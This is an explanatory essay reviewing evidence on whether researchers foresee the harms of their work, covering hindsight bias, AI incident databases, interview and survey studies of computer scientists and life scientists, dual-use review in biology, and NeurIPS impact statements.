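# Whether researchers can foresee the harms of their own research

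## What it means to foresee a harm

People sometimes use other researchers' results to do harm, and results can also do harm when everyone involved means well. Sociologists have asked since at least the 1930s why people fail to foresee such effects, and artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question practical. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) lists examples from computer science: methods that made deepfakes (synthetic images, video or audio of real people) possible and so helped to spread disinformation, models said to predict a person's sexual orientation, and language models that repeat social prejudice.

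Much of the protection against harm from research now depends on researchers' own forecasts. Machine learning conferences ask authors to consider what their papers might lead to, and the companies that train the most capable AI models assess the dangers of those models themselves. Both practices assume that researchers can foresee at least some of the harms of their own work.

Much research is dual-use, meaning that the same result can be used for good or harm. A program that clones voices can give speech back to a patient who has lost it, and it can also help a fraudster pose as a company's finance director. The fraud is an example of misuse, the harmful use of a result in a way its makers did not intend. Harm can also occur when no one intends it. McGregor (2021), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, mentions a user who was arrested after translation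 software turned "good morning" in their social media post into "attack them".

### Unintended and unanticipated

In a 1936 article, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", the sociologist Robert Merton named three things that keep people from anticipating the consequences of their actions. One is ignorance. Another is error, such as assuming that what worked last time will work again. The third is what he called "the imperious immediacy of interest", in which someone wants the immediate result so much that they don't consider its further effects.

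Later writers mostly replaced his word "unanticipated" with "unintended", wrongly treating the two as synonyms. An unintended consequence is an effect nobody aimed at, whether or not anyone expected it, while an unanticipated consequence is one that the people responsible did not expect. A company that sells a painkiller knowing that it upsets some stomachs anticipates that effect but does not intend it.

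Parvin and Pollock (2020) argue in *Unintended by Design* that the phrase "unintended consequences" has become an excuse. They describe a conversation, a composite of several they had had, between a feminist scholar and a "smart cities" enthusiast who wants a central control system to clear the road for ambulances. She raises mass surveillance, the danger that one hack could spread across a whole city, and the long wait the patient will face at the hospital anyway. He answers, "Sure. There are always unintended consequences." She has just foreseen these problems, but he treats them as accidents for policy makers or an ethics board to deal with later.

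A composite anecdote can't show how often researchers talk like this, but its logical point holds regardless and matters for any study of foresight. Where people expected a harm and went ahead anyway, better prediction would not have helped. Parvin and Pollock cite the policy analyst Frank de Zwart, who likewise complained that analysts of government like to assume officials did not know what would happen, when often they knew perfectly well. Do and colleagues deliberately use "unintended" for both expected and unexpected effects, so their findings cover researchers who did not see a problem and researchers who saw one and did not address it.

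### Four steps

Take the mistranslated greeting again. To foresee it, a researcher working on machine translation would have had to do four things.

1. Look. She has to spend some time asking what her system might do to people, which no part of building it forces her to do.
2. Think of the harm. It has to occur to her that a wrong translation could turn a friendly sentence into a threat.
3. Follow the result into use. Her method has to travel, in her mind, from a paper to a social network that translates posts automatically, and from there to someone in authority who acts on the translation without checking the original.
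4. Judge the likelihood. Of the many chains she could imagine, she has to decide which are probable enough to act on.

A researcher can fail at any one of these and do well at the others. Not thinking of a harm is different from thinking of it and judging it unlikely, but the two look identical from outside because in both cases nobody acted. They also need different remedies. A form that makes every author write a paragraph about harm gets people to look, but it won't supply an idea to an author who has none. A catalogue of past accidents supplies ideas but gives little indication of how probable each one is for a new system. Merton's obstacles divide in roughly the same way, with the pull of the immediate result mostly keeping researchers from looking, and ignorance and error interfering at later steps.

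### The Collingridge dilemma

Harms are hardest to foresee when foresight would be most useful. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in Britain, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can change it at little expense, but its effects are hard to know because they depend on wide use that has not happened yet. Once the technology is widely used, its effects are clear, but so much has grown up around it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended keeping technologies easy to correct rather than relying on better forecasts.

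A researcher about to publish is at the early stage of this dilemma. She can still alter, delay or withhold the result, so she has more control over it than she will have later, but she also knows less about how it will be used.

Early foresight seems possible in some cases, though some people take the dilemma to mean that it is hopeless. When a new result resembles an old one, the history of the old one is evidence of what harms the new one might cause. The scholar in the smart-cities conversation observes that neither the technologies nor the problems are new; earlier systems had already raised questions of surveillance and unequal treatment. The dilemma is most serious for results that resemble nothing already in use, and how many such results there are is an empirical question.

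### Keeping score

To find out whether researchers foresee harm well, someone has to compare what they predicted with what happened. Suppose a team draws up a list of 20 harms that its new model might cause. Five years later 8 distinct harms have come to light, and 5 of them were on the list. The other 3 are misses, harms that happened unpredicted. The 15 entries on the list that came to nothing are false alarms. Two fractions sum this up:

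- Precision is the share of predicted harms that happened: 5 out of 20, or 25%.
- Recall is the share of actual harms that someone had predicted: 5 out of 8, or 62.5%.

It is easy to raise either recall or precision by letting the other fall. If the team had listed 200 harms, including all 8 that occurred, its recall would have been 100% and its precision 4%. A long list may still be worth having if a false alarm takes an afternoon to check and a miss leads to deaths, but a list of 200 gives no reason to check any particular entry first.

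Both fractions depend on how the scoring is done. They count each harm as one, so an insulting chatbot reply weighs as much as a death. They also depend on when the scorer stops checking for harms, since a false alarm may come true later, and heavily on how loosely the scorer matches predictions to events. "Fraud" on the team's list would match almost any scam, but "criminals clone an executive's voice to order a bank transfer" would match very few. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) uses 1,901 AI incidents to test the risk disclosures that companies file with the US financial regulator. It counts an incident as covered if the company had disclosed that type of risk. A stricter comparison with the wording of the filings would have counted fewer incidents as covered.

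Forecasts can be tested more precisely when they include probabilities. If a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, about one in ten of the harms they gave a 10% chance will happen.

Calculating any of these scores requires predictions written down beforehand. In AI, the obvious source is the impact statement, a passage in which authors describe how their work might affect society. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required impact statements in 2020 and replaced them with a checklist in 2021.

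### Hindsight, useful warnings and vague ones

Without a written record, people rely on memory, and they remember their own uncertainty badly. Once they know how something turned out, they think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The classic evidence is in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper.

Fischhoff gave students a description, about 150 words long, of an event they were unlikely to know, such as the campaign that the British began in 1814 against the Gurkas of Nepal. He asked them to estimate the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence that reported one of the outcomes as the true one. Each of these four groups got a different outcome, so three of them were told something false. Fischhoff ran this six times, with different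 events and students, which made 24 comparisons. In all 24, the students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability than the students who had read no outcome, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one run, students who had read no outcome gave a British victory a probability of 34%, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57%.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. The instruction had little effect, and they still rated the outcome 9.2 points more probable than students who had not been told it. When asked to guess how students who did not know the outcome had answered, they overestimated the probability by 8.7 points. He also reports a study in which people forecast the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, then tried to recall their forecasts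 between two weeks and six months after the trips. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events that occurred.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 paper. One succeeded, with 890 participants and a sizeable average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The entry lists the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures, which is a reason not to rely on Fischhoff's exact figures. Hindsight bias has much broader support, from hundreds of papers on subjects as different as medical diagnoses and labour disputes, and it would be surprising if it didn't also affect judgments about research harms.

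When a critic says after a scandal that any competent researcher would have seen it coming, or a researcher recalls having had doubts all along, the scandal may already have altered their judgement. In Fischhoff's data, learning that an outcome had happened produced the largest relative rise in its judged probability when it had seemed least likely, so the distortion is probably worst for the harms that were hardest to foresee.

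Written predictions avoid the problem of memory, but they are hard to score because a good warning can prevent the harm it predicts. For example, a researcher might correctly warn her laboratory that fraudsters will use its voice-cloning model, and the laboratory might prevent the fraud by withholding the model. A scorer who knows only the prediction and the outcome would count a false alarm, and her precision would fall because the laboratory heeded her warning. Researchers can partly fix this by writing predictions as conditionals ("if we release this without checks on who uses it, then...") and noting whether anyone acted on them. This keeps the warning from counting as an error, but it doesn't show that the warning was correct, since nobody can observe what would have happened if the laboratory had released the model.

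No outcome can count against a vague prediction. "This technology could be misused" will always be true of almost any technology. Adding a probability usually doesn't make a prediction about a single event testable. Fischhoff gives the example of someone who puts the chance of a thermonuclear war during the 1960s at 7%, or at 98.6%. No such war occurred, but that disproves only an estimate of 100%. A prediction is testable if it specifies who will do what to whom and by when, or if it is one of many probabilities that someone can check together.

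### Where the record of actual harms comes from

The other half of the comparison, the list of harms that happened, usually comes from an incident database, a public collection of reported cases in which AI systems caused harm. McGregor described the design of one of the best known, the AI Incident Database, which is modeled on the accident records that helped make flying safe. It also includes near misses, in which an AI system came very close to harming someone or something outside the laboratory. Each entry consists of one or more reports from the popular, trade and academic press, and often several. The entry on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes had 18 reports. Researchers also often use the AIAAIC repository and an OECD monitor that gathers cases automatically.

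These databases hold only what somebody noticed, wrote about and submitted. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters that a harm must pass through. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as its cause and report it, and the database has to pick up the report. The paper gives the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. The harm is real but spread across many people. No single resident can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anybody has identified the pattern.

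Each filter loses some kinds of incident more than others. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the press prefers surprising or controversial cases, that only a very small fraction of what it prints reaches the AI Incident Database, and that almost all of that fraction is in English. McGregor had hoped that the number of reports on an incident would indicate how much interest it aroused, but according to the same paper, a high count often comes from one volunteer submitting many links. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that coverage of AI risks varies by country and, within the United States, by outlets' political leaning.

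Slow harms are the most likely to be missing from incident databases. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, point out that both databases they used define an incident as a single event, which excludes harms that build up over months or years, such as a decline in critical thinking. They also suspect that deepfakes get too much coverage and that faults in how companies build and test their systems get too little, partly because companies don't have to report them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that dependency and subtle persuasion are also likely to be missed, because they rarely produce an event that anyone could report.

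Gaps like these can change a score substantially. If 2 of the 15 false alarms from the team with 20 predictions had in fact happened without reaching the press, along with 4 harms that nobody predicted or reported, the team's true precision would be 35% (7 out of 20) rather than 25%, and its true recall would be 50% (7 out of 14) rather than 62.5%. There is some reason to expect measured recall to be too high, because researchers read the same newspapers that feed the databases and may well think of the harms that newspapers tend to cover.

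The databases also contain almost nothing about what developers expected. McGregor lists the facts that the AI Incident Database logs for each report, such as its title, source, author and date. Li and colleagues coded 499 incidents involving generative AI by what had gone wrong. They marked malicious use 198 times and "unanticipated use", where a developer had failed to anticipate a plausible use of the system, only 6 times. A news story about a deepfake scam describes the scammer and the victim, but readers can seldom tell from it what, if anything, the model's developers had thought about beforehand. The low count therefore doesn't show that developers foresaw nearly all the other incidents.

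## Whether researchers look for harms and say what they find

Several groups have asked researchers in computer science and the life sciences whether they look for harms, which incident databases can't show. The answers mostly agree. Researchers call the question important, but few set aside time for it. A paper that doesn't mention harm is harder to interpret, because its author may have seen no harm, or may have seen one and had reasons not to report it.

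### Computer scientists at universities

Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at 10 North American research universities, half of them professors and half PhD students or postdocs. All did applied work that had led, or could lead, to systems for the general public. Nine had released a public product, according to the paper, though its participant table marks eleven.

All 20 said that researchers should think about unintended consequences throughout a project. They themselves did so only when a grant application, an ethics form or a conference required it, or when the subject came up by chance in lab meetings. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none.

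Eighteen of them also recalled research of their own that had unintended consequences in testing or after release, and 13 described how the experience changed their later decisions. Some adjusted the project or called in an expert, and others turned the problem into a new research topic. Three dropped a project or an idea. One PhD student in augmented reality changed topics after Reddit comments on a video of her research raised something she hadn't thought about. Another student's group put a language-processing demo online, expecting few people to try it. The public sent it more than a million inputs meant to make it fail, and she spent nights debugging it and answering critics on Twitter.

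Two researchers discovered problems after publication and wanted to add warnings to their papers. They found they couldn't do so without retracting the papers or adding a good deal of new research, so neither warning appeared.

According to Do and colleagues, researchers didn't look for harms mainly because they had no method for it and were in a hurry. None reported using the card decks and similar aids that already exist. They hurried because universities reward frequent publication. An assistant professor of machine learning said he didn't want to stop and think about consequences because he wanted to "keep going" and get results, which is close to what Merton meant by the immediacy of interest.

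Many also assumed that someone else was looking for harms. PhD students relied on their supervisors to spot problems, while several professors thought ethics courses had prepared the students. Some relied on their university's institutional review board, the committee that approves research on human subjects, although the US federal rule for these boards bars them from considering a study's effects on society at large. Others thought their work was too well-meant or too preliminary to need checking, but none could say at what stage they would start checking.

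Twenty interviews can't show how common any of this is. But the people who accepted knew from the invitation that the study was about anticipating unintended consequences, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues. Even they didn't routinely try to anticipate the unintended consequences of their research.

*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports a milder result from an anonymous online survey of people who work on language processing, run from April to June 2022. Of the 48 who completed it, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, and 46% said they thought about it often or always. When respondents were asked what they did to prevent misuse of their work, the most common answer, given by 31.8%, was that they did nothing. Another 22.7% said they chose tasks they believed were hard to misuse, but didn't explain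 how they recognised such tasks.

The 46% is compatible with what Do and colleagues heard, since someone can think about misuse often and still have no procedure for checking a project. It is also probably too high. Another 208 people started the survey and didn't finish, and Kaffee and colleagues suspect that those who cared about misuse were more likely to get to the end. (Not all of them did care. One left the comment "Please don't ruin science.")

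### Researchers inside companies

Company researchers might look harder for harms than other researchers, because their results can go straight into products. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024) interviewed 25 researchers from 12 technology companies, two of whom had since moved to universities. Some started looking for harms once they knew that a product team would use their work. One machine-learning researcher said that their team had been "just doing [their] own thing" while the work was theoretical, and began to ask what could go wrong when it went into products.

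Often, though, researchers didn't know how their work was being used. One said that non-disclosure agreements between teams kept researchers from learning whether a product team had adopted their results. Another published a paper on the limitations of some image-description models after the product team had already built the models into new features.

All but two of the 25 also confused the effects of research on society with research integrity or the treatment of study participants. When asked about a time the team had assessed the possible harm of its research, one described protecting the privacy of participants abroad. This confusion makes it harder to measure how much researchers look for harms to society. Some scientists who tell a survey that they consider the ethics of their work will be thinking of matters such as participants' consent.

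Researchers who did see a harm had reasons to keep it to themselves. A junior researcher working on a face-swapping algorithm considered how people might misuse it, especially users under 18, but never mentioned this: "I don't want to be a buzz killer when my manager is very excited". Another said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had made colleagues reluctant to mention possible harms to their managers. The newest member of one team preferred to talk about how the research could help people, and worried that talking about harm would hinder their career. Junior researchers were the most reluctant to speak up, though they often work most closely with the details of a system.

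Deng and colleagues can't say how many people keep quiet like this, and people who are afraid to tell a manager may not tell an interviewer either. Participants in 11 of the study's sessions declined to be recorded, but either fear or ordinary commercial secrecy could explain this.

The study also produced a 16-question assessment template as a remedy. The 25 researchers helped design it, along with 16 people with experience of impact assessments or of responsible computing more broadly. It went through seven versions. An opening video explains that the subject is harm to society, not to study participants. Researchers filling it in then describe the project's background and intended uses, who might be affected, and the best case for each group. Next, they list harms that might result from accidental misuse, deliberate abuse or the intended use itself. Finally, they rank the harms by features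 such as likelihood and size and write down what they, or somebody else, could do about them.

Fifteen research interns at one large company tried the template for a week on their current projects. Deng and colleagues would have preferred full-time researchers, but those researchers hesitated to give up the time, and some feared that rivals would learn their unpublished ideas. Because of this concern about confidentiality, Deng and colleagues didn't analyse what the interns wrote, so they could measure whether the interns found the template useful but not whether the harms they listed were plausible.

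### The life sciences, after years of guidance

Biologists have had official guidance on dual use for much longer. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) traces the main efforts to 2003, when 32 mostly American journal editors agreed to modify or reject papers whose publication would do more harm than good. A US National Academies report also listed seven kinds of experiment that should get a security review, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible. If guidance and time were enough, life scientists should by now routinely look for harms.

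In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) surveyed 127 life scientists at one prestigious US university, all from labs that manipulate DNA or RNA in living things or viruses. They asked how often a typical scientist in the respondent's field should consider a given risk and how often the respondent considered it, so they could compare the scientists' behavior with their own standard. One group answered about lab accidents, another about deliberate misuse of material from the lab, and a third about misuse of published information.

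| | Lab accidents | Deliberate misuse | Misuse of published information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Felt at least an unofficial responsibility to consider the risk | 71% | 82% | 93% |
| Had formal training on it | 70% | 13% | 7% |
| Faculty who met their own standard | 3 of 6 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 6 |
| Students, postdocs and staff who met their own standard | 4 of 19 | 1 of 24 | 4 of 22 |

The groups are very small, so only large differences are informative. Nearly everyone felt responsible for the misuse of published information, but hardly anyone had training in it. Most of those below faculty level had never or almost never considered either kind of misuse in connection with their own lab. Large majorities said the subject almost never came up in their lab meetings.

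Perhaps these scientists rarely think about misuse because their work is harmless. Of the 91 who answered a question about harm, 71 said their lab could do little or no harm even if it were careless. They may be right, since almost all worked at the lower biosafety levels. But most had barely considered the matter, so their confidence is weak evidence that the work is harmless. Greene and colleagues also point out that research involving no dangerous pathogen, such as computer modeling of viral function, can still have dual-use potential.

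Most respondents said that career pressures discourage scientists from considering risks, and only seven said that these pressures encourage it. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated the burden of dealing with dangerous information at 2.39 during study design and 3.29 during writing and publication. Conferences ask for impact statements at this later, more burdensome stage. Sixteen of the company researchers whom Deng and colleagues interviewed said that they began to think about their statements only when the paper was nearly due.

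These results come from one university, and about half of the scientists invited didn't reply. Greene and colleagues argue that the non-respondents would probably have been less engaged, which seems right for a survey on this subject.

Discussions in Switzerland suggest that whether life scientists look for potential misuse depends on their field. Oeschger and Jenal (2018), in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, report on meetings with 46 scientists from most of the country's academic life science institutions. Those who worked with dangerous infectious agents, and some synthetic biologists, said they considered misuse when designing experiments and discussed it regularly with colleagues. Participants thought awareness was low outside these fields, including among biosafety officers and institute managers. Of more than 30 institutes, only one had specific guidelines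 for responsible behaviour.

The difference between fields probably has more to do with the hazard itself than with guidance, which was available to all of them. Researchers who handle influenza virus have to think about what would happen if it escaped, which easily leads them to think about someone stealing it. Language-processing researchers don't handle dangerous material that would prompt the same thoughts.

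### Why reviewers flag so little

Journals and funders could catch what scientists overlook. Rappert collected the results of their reviews up to early 2014 and found that they had flagged almost nothing. Of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to the journals of the American Society for Microbiology, 3 went to additional security review. Nature's publishing group identified dual-use potential in 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 and rejected none for that reason. According to figures the US National Institutes of Health compiled in 2012, only 10 of 785 projects that used especially dangerous pathogens or toxins counted as "dual-use research of concern", the official term for work that someone could directly misapply to do harm.

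The reassuring explanation is that very little research is dangerous. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) gives this some support for synthetic biology, arguing that official discussions misplace the danger because making a biological weapon takes practical skills and organisation that nobody can get from reading a paper. Most of the Swiss scientists likewise doubted that terrorists would turn to cutting-edge methods when natural pathogens are easy to find.

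Rappert offers less reassuring explanations. Many reviews rely on scientists to notice that their own work might be dangerous, but studies have found that few scientists know much about the issue. Scientists also have an obvious interest in their work being judged safe. Reviewers usually look at one paper at a time, and a single paper seldom adds enough to what is already public to be easily called dangerous. Reviewers also tend to take the benefits of research for granted while asking for proof of the risks. He thinks that the risks would hardly ever outweigh the benefits when judged this way.

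The low counts don't show which explanation is right, because there is no agreed figure for how many of those papers were dangerous. Greene and colleagues mention a study in which experts disagreed widely about what fraction of synthetic biology research has dual-use potential. Still, the fact that reviewers rarely raised concerns is poor evidence that the papers were safe.

Some scientists also act on their worries without telling a reviewer. Rappert cites a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in which nearly one in six said that worries about bioterrorism had changed whether they did a piece of work, whom they did it with or how they communicated it. Only 16% of those invited completed the survey, so the true proportion could be much lower. Still, a scientist who quietly drops an experiment because of such worries has looked for harm and found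 it, and leaves no paper for anyone to flag. Occasionally the decision is public, as in 2013, when the scientists who discovered a new botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence until someone developed an antitoxin.

### What silence means

When a paper doesn't mention harm, the most common reason is probably that the author never looked for any. Most of what university computer scientists told Do and colleagues fits this explanation, as does the fact that many biologists had never considered misuse.

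There is some evidence that a short prompt helps researchers think of harms. Two of the company researchers began by telling Deng and colleagues that they had no need to assess the impact of their work. One, a computational biologist, could think only of bioweapons and expected the government to notice anyone who tried to build them. The other trusted financial regulation and the company's lawyers and security engineers. While working through the template in the same hour, both thought of accidental misuses of their research and agreed that these were worth writing down. Kaffee and colleagues likewise found that people could name harmful uses for their own tasks when asked in a survey.

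The researcher with the face-swapping algorithm, by contrast, saw a harm and hid it. Grant applications encourage a milder form of this behaviour. A postdoc told Do and colleagues that applicants usually describe the impact of their research in a positive light because they want the money.

Other cases are hard to classify even with the researcher's own account. One student in the same study worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. The student hadn't anticipated this, but also said it was "kind of why they were funding us". Marris and colleagues describe something similar in institutions, using the scholar Steve Rayner's term "uncomfortable knowledge" for facts that organisations shut out because they would interfere with their goals, sometimes without anyone deciding to. These can include facts that make a danger look smaller,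 such as the practical skill needed to make a weapon, which they say both promoters of synthetic biology and biosecurity officials ignored.

An experiment could test whether researchers fail to see harms or see them and don't report them. Experimenters would ask authors working on similar papers to list the harms their work might cause, telling half that the list would appear under their names and the other half that nobody could trace it to them. Both groups would be asked to look for harms in the same way, so extra harms in the anonymous lists would be ones that authors see but won't publish. A third group would not be asked anything. Comparing its published papers with the signed lists would show how many more harms authors find when asked to look, although some of the difference would be harms they already knew about and hadn't bothered to mention.

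Anonymity might also make people careless. An expert who helped Deng and colleagues said that assessments in one organisation improved drastically once researchers learned that their managers and some senior executives would read them. So an audience can make people try harder as well as frighten them. The anonymous lists could therefore be no longer than the signed ones even if authors were leaving harms out of the signed ones.

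Documents from before publication would avoid that problem. If a harm appears in a draft, an email or the minutes of a meeting but not in the paper, somebody noticed it and it was left out. Such records would also be better evidence than interviews, where people may claim to have had doubts before publication that they actually developed afterwards. The records would still miss worries that an author never wrote down.

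### Whose job it is

Some researchers say they shouldn't have to look for harms at all. A PhD student told Do and colleagues that some fellow researchers think scientists should do the research and leave its wider effects to policymakers or someone else. Several company researchers said product teams should handle those effects, and one called it "unfair to expect us to mitigate harms" when product people were the ones misusing the research.

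Judging misuse requires knowing who might want to do harm and what they are capable of, and Rappert notes that practising scientists often know neither. An expert in computer graphics, for example, has no special insight into fraud. A bad assessment might even be worse than none if it persuades others that someone competent has checked.

The Swiss scientists took the opposite view. They told Oeschger and Jenal that life scientists were best placed to evaluate misuse because it takes expert knowledge of the research, and most of them therefore saw little use in national regulation. They also had little enthusiasm for a code of conduct, which the organisers had hoped to write, and the project ended with an information brochure instead. Both groups hold views about expertise that are convenient for them, since deferring to specialists spares the computer scientists a chore and distrusting outsiders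 helps the biologists avoid regulation. A few of the Swiss participants thought education wasn't enough. They pointed out that competition for grants discourages scientists from volunteering information about risks, and suggested that funders pay extra for projects that study those risks.

Both groups are partly right, because researchers know what their results can do, while others know more about how people will use them. Leaving harms to specialists fails when no specialist has the job, or when the one who does hears about the research too late. Review boards for human subjects can't consider effects on society, and Rappert reports doubts about whether university biosafety committees know enough about would-be attackers. One of the researchers in companies said that product teams generally don't read the papers.

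A postdoc in the study by Do and colleagues said that people who bring new ideas into the world should at least be able to say whether they have tried to work out the implications, a more modest demand than a full assessment. One of the experts who advised Deng and colleagues would let researchers hand the problem to someone else if they write down who that is. Under that rule, the machine translation researcher could leave estimating how often police act on a mistranslated post to someone able to do it, but she would have to tell that person that her system sometimes turns a greeting into a threat.

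## Which harms researchers think of

Even a researcher who sets aside time to look for harms can't judge how likely a harm is, or do anything to prevent it, if she doesn't think of it. Some writers on AI call not thinking of a harm a "failure of imagination." They took the phrase from a 1962 book about technological forecasts, where it had a narrower meaning.

### Clarke on nerve and imagination

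In his book *Profiles of the Future*, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected confident predictions that had turned out wrong and divided them into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In 2017 a blog published shortened versions of his chapters on these failures, titled *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* and *Arthur C. Clarke: use your imagination to see the future*.

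In a failure of nerve, a forecaster has all the facts he needs but can't accept what follows from them. The astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to have demonstrated that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air. At about the same time, the Wright brothers were fitting a petrol engine to wings. According to Clarke, Newcomb had imagination, since he allowed that a wholly new discovery, such as a way to neutralise gravity, might make flight practical, but he didn't see that the existing means were enough. In 1941 another astronomer calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons to take one pound to the moon and back. Clarke put the real figure at about one ton. The astronomer's arithmetic was faultless, but it assumed a hugely wasteful route, and rocket pioneers had published the correct results years before.

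A failure of imagination, as Clarke first defined it, happens when a forecaster reasons well from the known facts but doesn't allow for a crucial fact that is still undiscovered. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody could ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. The spectroscope, which reveals it from their light, proved him wrong. The physicist Ernest Rutherford, who worked out much of the atom's structure, mocked people who expected to harness its energy. Five years after his death, physicists started the first chain reaction. Rutherford hadn't considered that someone might discover a nuclear reaction that releases more energy than it takes to start.

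Clarke thought these failures less blameworthy than failures of nerve, and said that no one could have imagined the spectroscope. Asking researchers to do better would have little point if all failures of imagination were like Comte's. But Clarke later used "failure of imagination" more broadly. In his 1970 magazine article *The Future Isn't What It Used to Be*, he described a chief engineer of the British post office who saw no need for the telephone because Britain had plenty of messenger boys. The engineer knew what the invention did but, Clarke wrote, couldn't picture it changing business and social life. Researchers who miss a harm are usually more like this engineer than like Comte, because they know their own result well and fail to think of something people could do with it.

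Clarke chose his examples because the predictions had failed, so they can't show how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible. Most of them are also about whether a machine would work, not whom it would hurt. His own forecasts show that someone who imagines harms as freely as he imagined the future will raise many false alarms. The 1970 article describes home screens on which people can read any newspaper in the world, but also whale ranches, household servants bred from chimpanzees, and the slow disappearance of the city. Clarke offered these as possible futures and didn't claim to know which would happen.

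### What authors wrote when NeurIPS asked

In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) applied Clarke's distinction to AI. They think failures of nerve are now a smaller concern, because recent advances have led people to believe that AI can help with almost any problem. They use "failure of imagination" to mean an overly simple picture of the future, which is closer to the telephone example than to the spectroscope example.

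Researchers read preprints of 35 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020, the year it required impact statements, and picked out themes in what the authors wrote. Six of the themes worried the researchers.

| Worrying pattern | Example from a statement |
| --- | --- |
| Leaving people out, typically minorities | The work poses no foreseeable risks to "defense, security, and other sensitive fields" |
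| Passing responsibility to others | "Some engineers" might deliberately use the algorithm to harm a system's performance |
| Taking technical progress for a benefit | Machine learning for robotics could revolutionise technology |
| Using the topic as a limit | The work is theoretical and "so is its likely current broader impact" |
| Netting harms off against benefits | The benefits of basic research on public datasets far outweigh the risks "further downstream" |
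| Being certain of no harm | A failure of the method "will not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences" |

Authors often left people out by defining harm too narrowly. Some counted only war, government abuses or mass disaster as harm. Others considered only benefits to companies and governments, or treated harm as whatever might obstruct the technology's adoption. None of these accounts includes a person who loses a job or is humiliated because of a system. Even a worthy topic could limit authors' thinking. Papers on fairness sometimes didn't mention that their own methods might have bad effects, and authors who worked on defending AI systems from attack tended to assume that such work could only do good.

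Boyarskaya and colleagues also found four habits that encouraged them:

- Some authors considered several groups of people, or effects at several scales, from individuals to the environment.
- Some admitted that they couldn't foresee the effects, or said that experts in the field of application should be involved.
- Some examined the risks of the remedy as well as those of the problem. One statement warned that people might rely too much on fully automated methods.
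- Some gave concrete examples, such as possible harm to the people whom crowdsourcing sites pay to review and label data.

Good and bad habits can occur in the same statement. The paper that warned about engineers was also the example of considering several groups, because it discussed effects on researchers, engineers and society. The two kinds of habit are sometimes hard to tell apart. One theory paper suggested that its impact was only theoretical, which worried Boyarskaya and colleagues. Another said that its impact was "difficult to ascertain" because it was mainly theoretical, which encouraged them. The second statement is more honest about uncertainty, but neither names a specific harm, and Boyarskaya and colleagues note that admitting uncertainty can be a pitfall.

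Failures of imagination may not have caused all six patterns. An author who says that benefits outweigh downstream risks has presumably thought of some risks, and one who blames engineers has thought of a misuse. These authors may not have taken the harm seriously, or may have preferred not to dwell on it in a paper they wanted people to admire.

Boyarskaya and colleagues "conjecture" that researchers often miss harms through failures of imagination, but their evidence can't confirm this. They read only 35 papers, chosen because the preprints were online before a workshop deadline, and don't report how many showed each pattern. They didn't interview the authors, so they couldn't tell whether an author had never thought of a harm or had thought of it and left it out. They also didn't check any statement against later events, which would have been impossible in the year the papers appeared.

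### Working through people, features and circumstances

Boyarskaya and colleagues think checklists, an obvious remedy for a lack of ideas, are often too general to capture the differences between technologies and between the people they affect. Checklists can also narrow the imagination, because they contain unstated assumptions about what counts as harm. The research literature is similarly limited. It mostly discusses allocational harm, in which a computer system unfairly denies people a resource or an opportunity, and representational harm, in which it portrays a group unfairly. An author who turns to this literature for ideas could easily miss emotional distress, physical injury or the loss of control over one's own decisions.

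Boyarskaya and colleagues propose that researchers instead work through the particular system, starting with the people it might affect. These include people who never use it, such as an academic whom students rate on a website. For each group, the researcher considers how vulnerable its members are and how much control they have over the system. She then considers what the system lets people do, which designers call its affordances. A search engine and a specialised prediction program expose different people to harm because people interact with them differently. Finally, she considers the circumstances of use, which cover what might be harmed (someone's well-being, opportunities or dignity, for example), how the harm would come about, and whether it would come from the system's output or from the process that produced it.

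The researcher working on machine translation could use this method to find the mistranslated greeting. The people affected include the author of the post, who may never see the translation and so can't correct it. The researcher still has to think of the police herself, because they aren't part of the method, but it makes this easier by having her ask who might read the translation.

Thinking through the circumstances in which an algorithm will be used can also help researchers question the belief that a general-purpose algorithm is neutral. Boyarskaya and colleagues give the example of programs that classify the sentiment of a text, which researchers first built to assess product reviews and people later used to predict suicidal intent. A developer who thought only about reviews would probably have considered errors a minor nuisance. Researchers who doubt that they can list every bad use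 might instead list the uses they consider safe, but Boyarskaya and colleagues warn that those uses may not serve everyone's needs.

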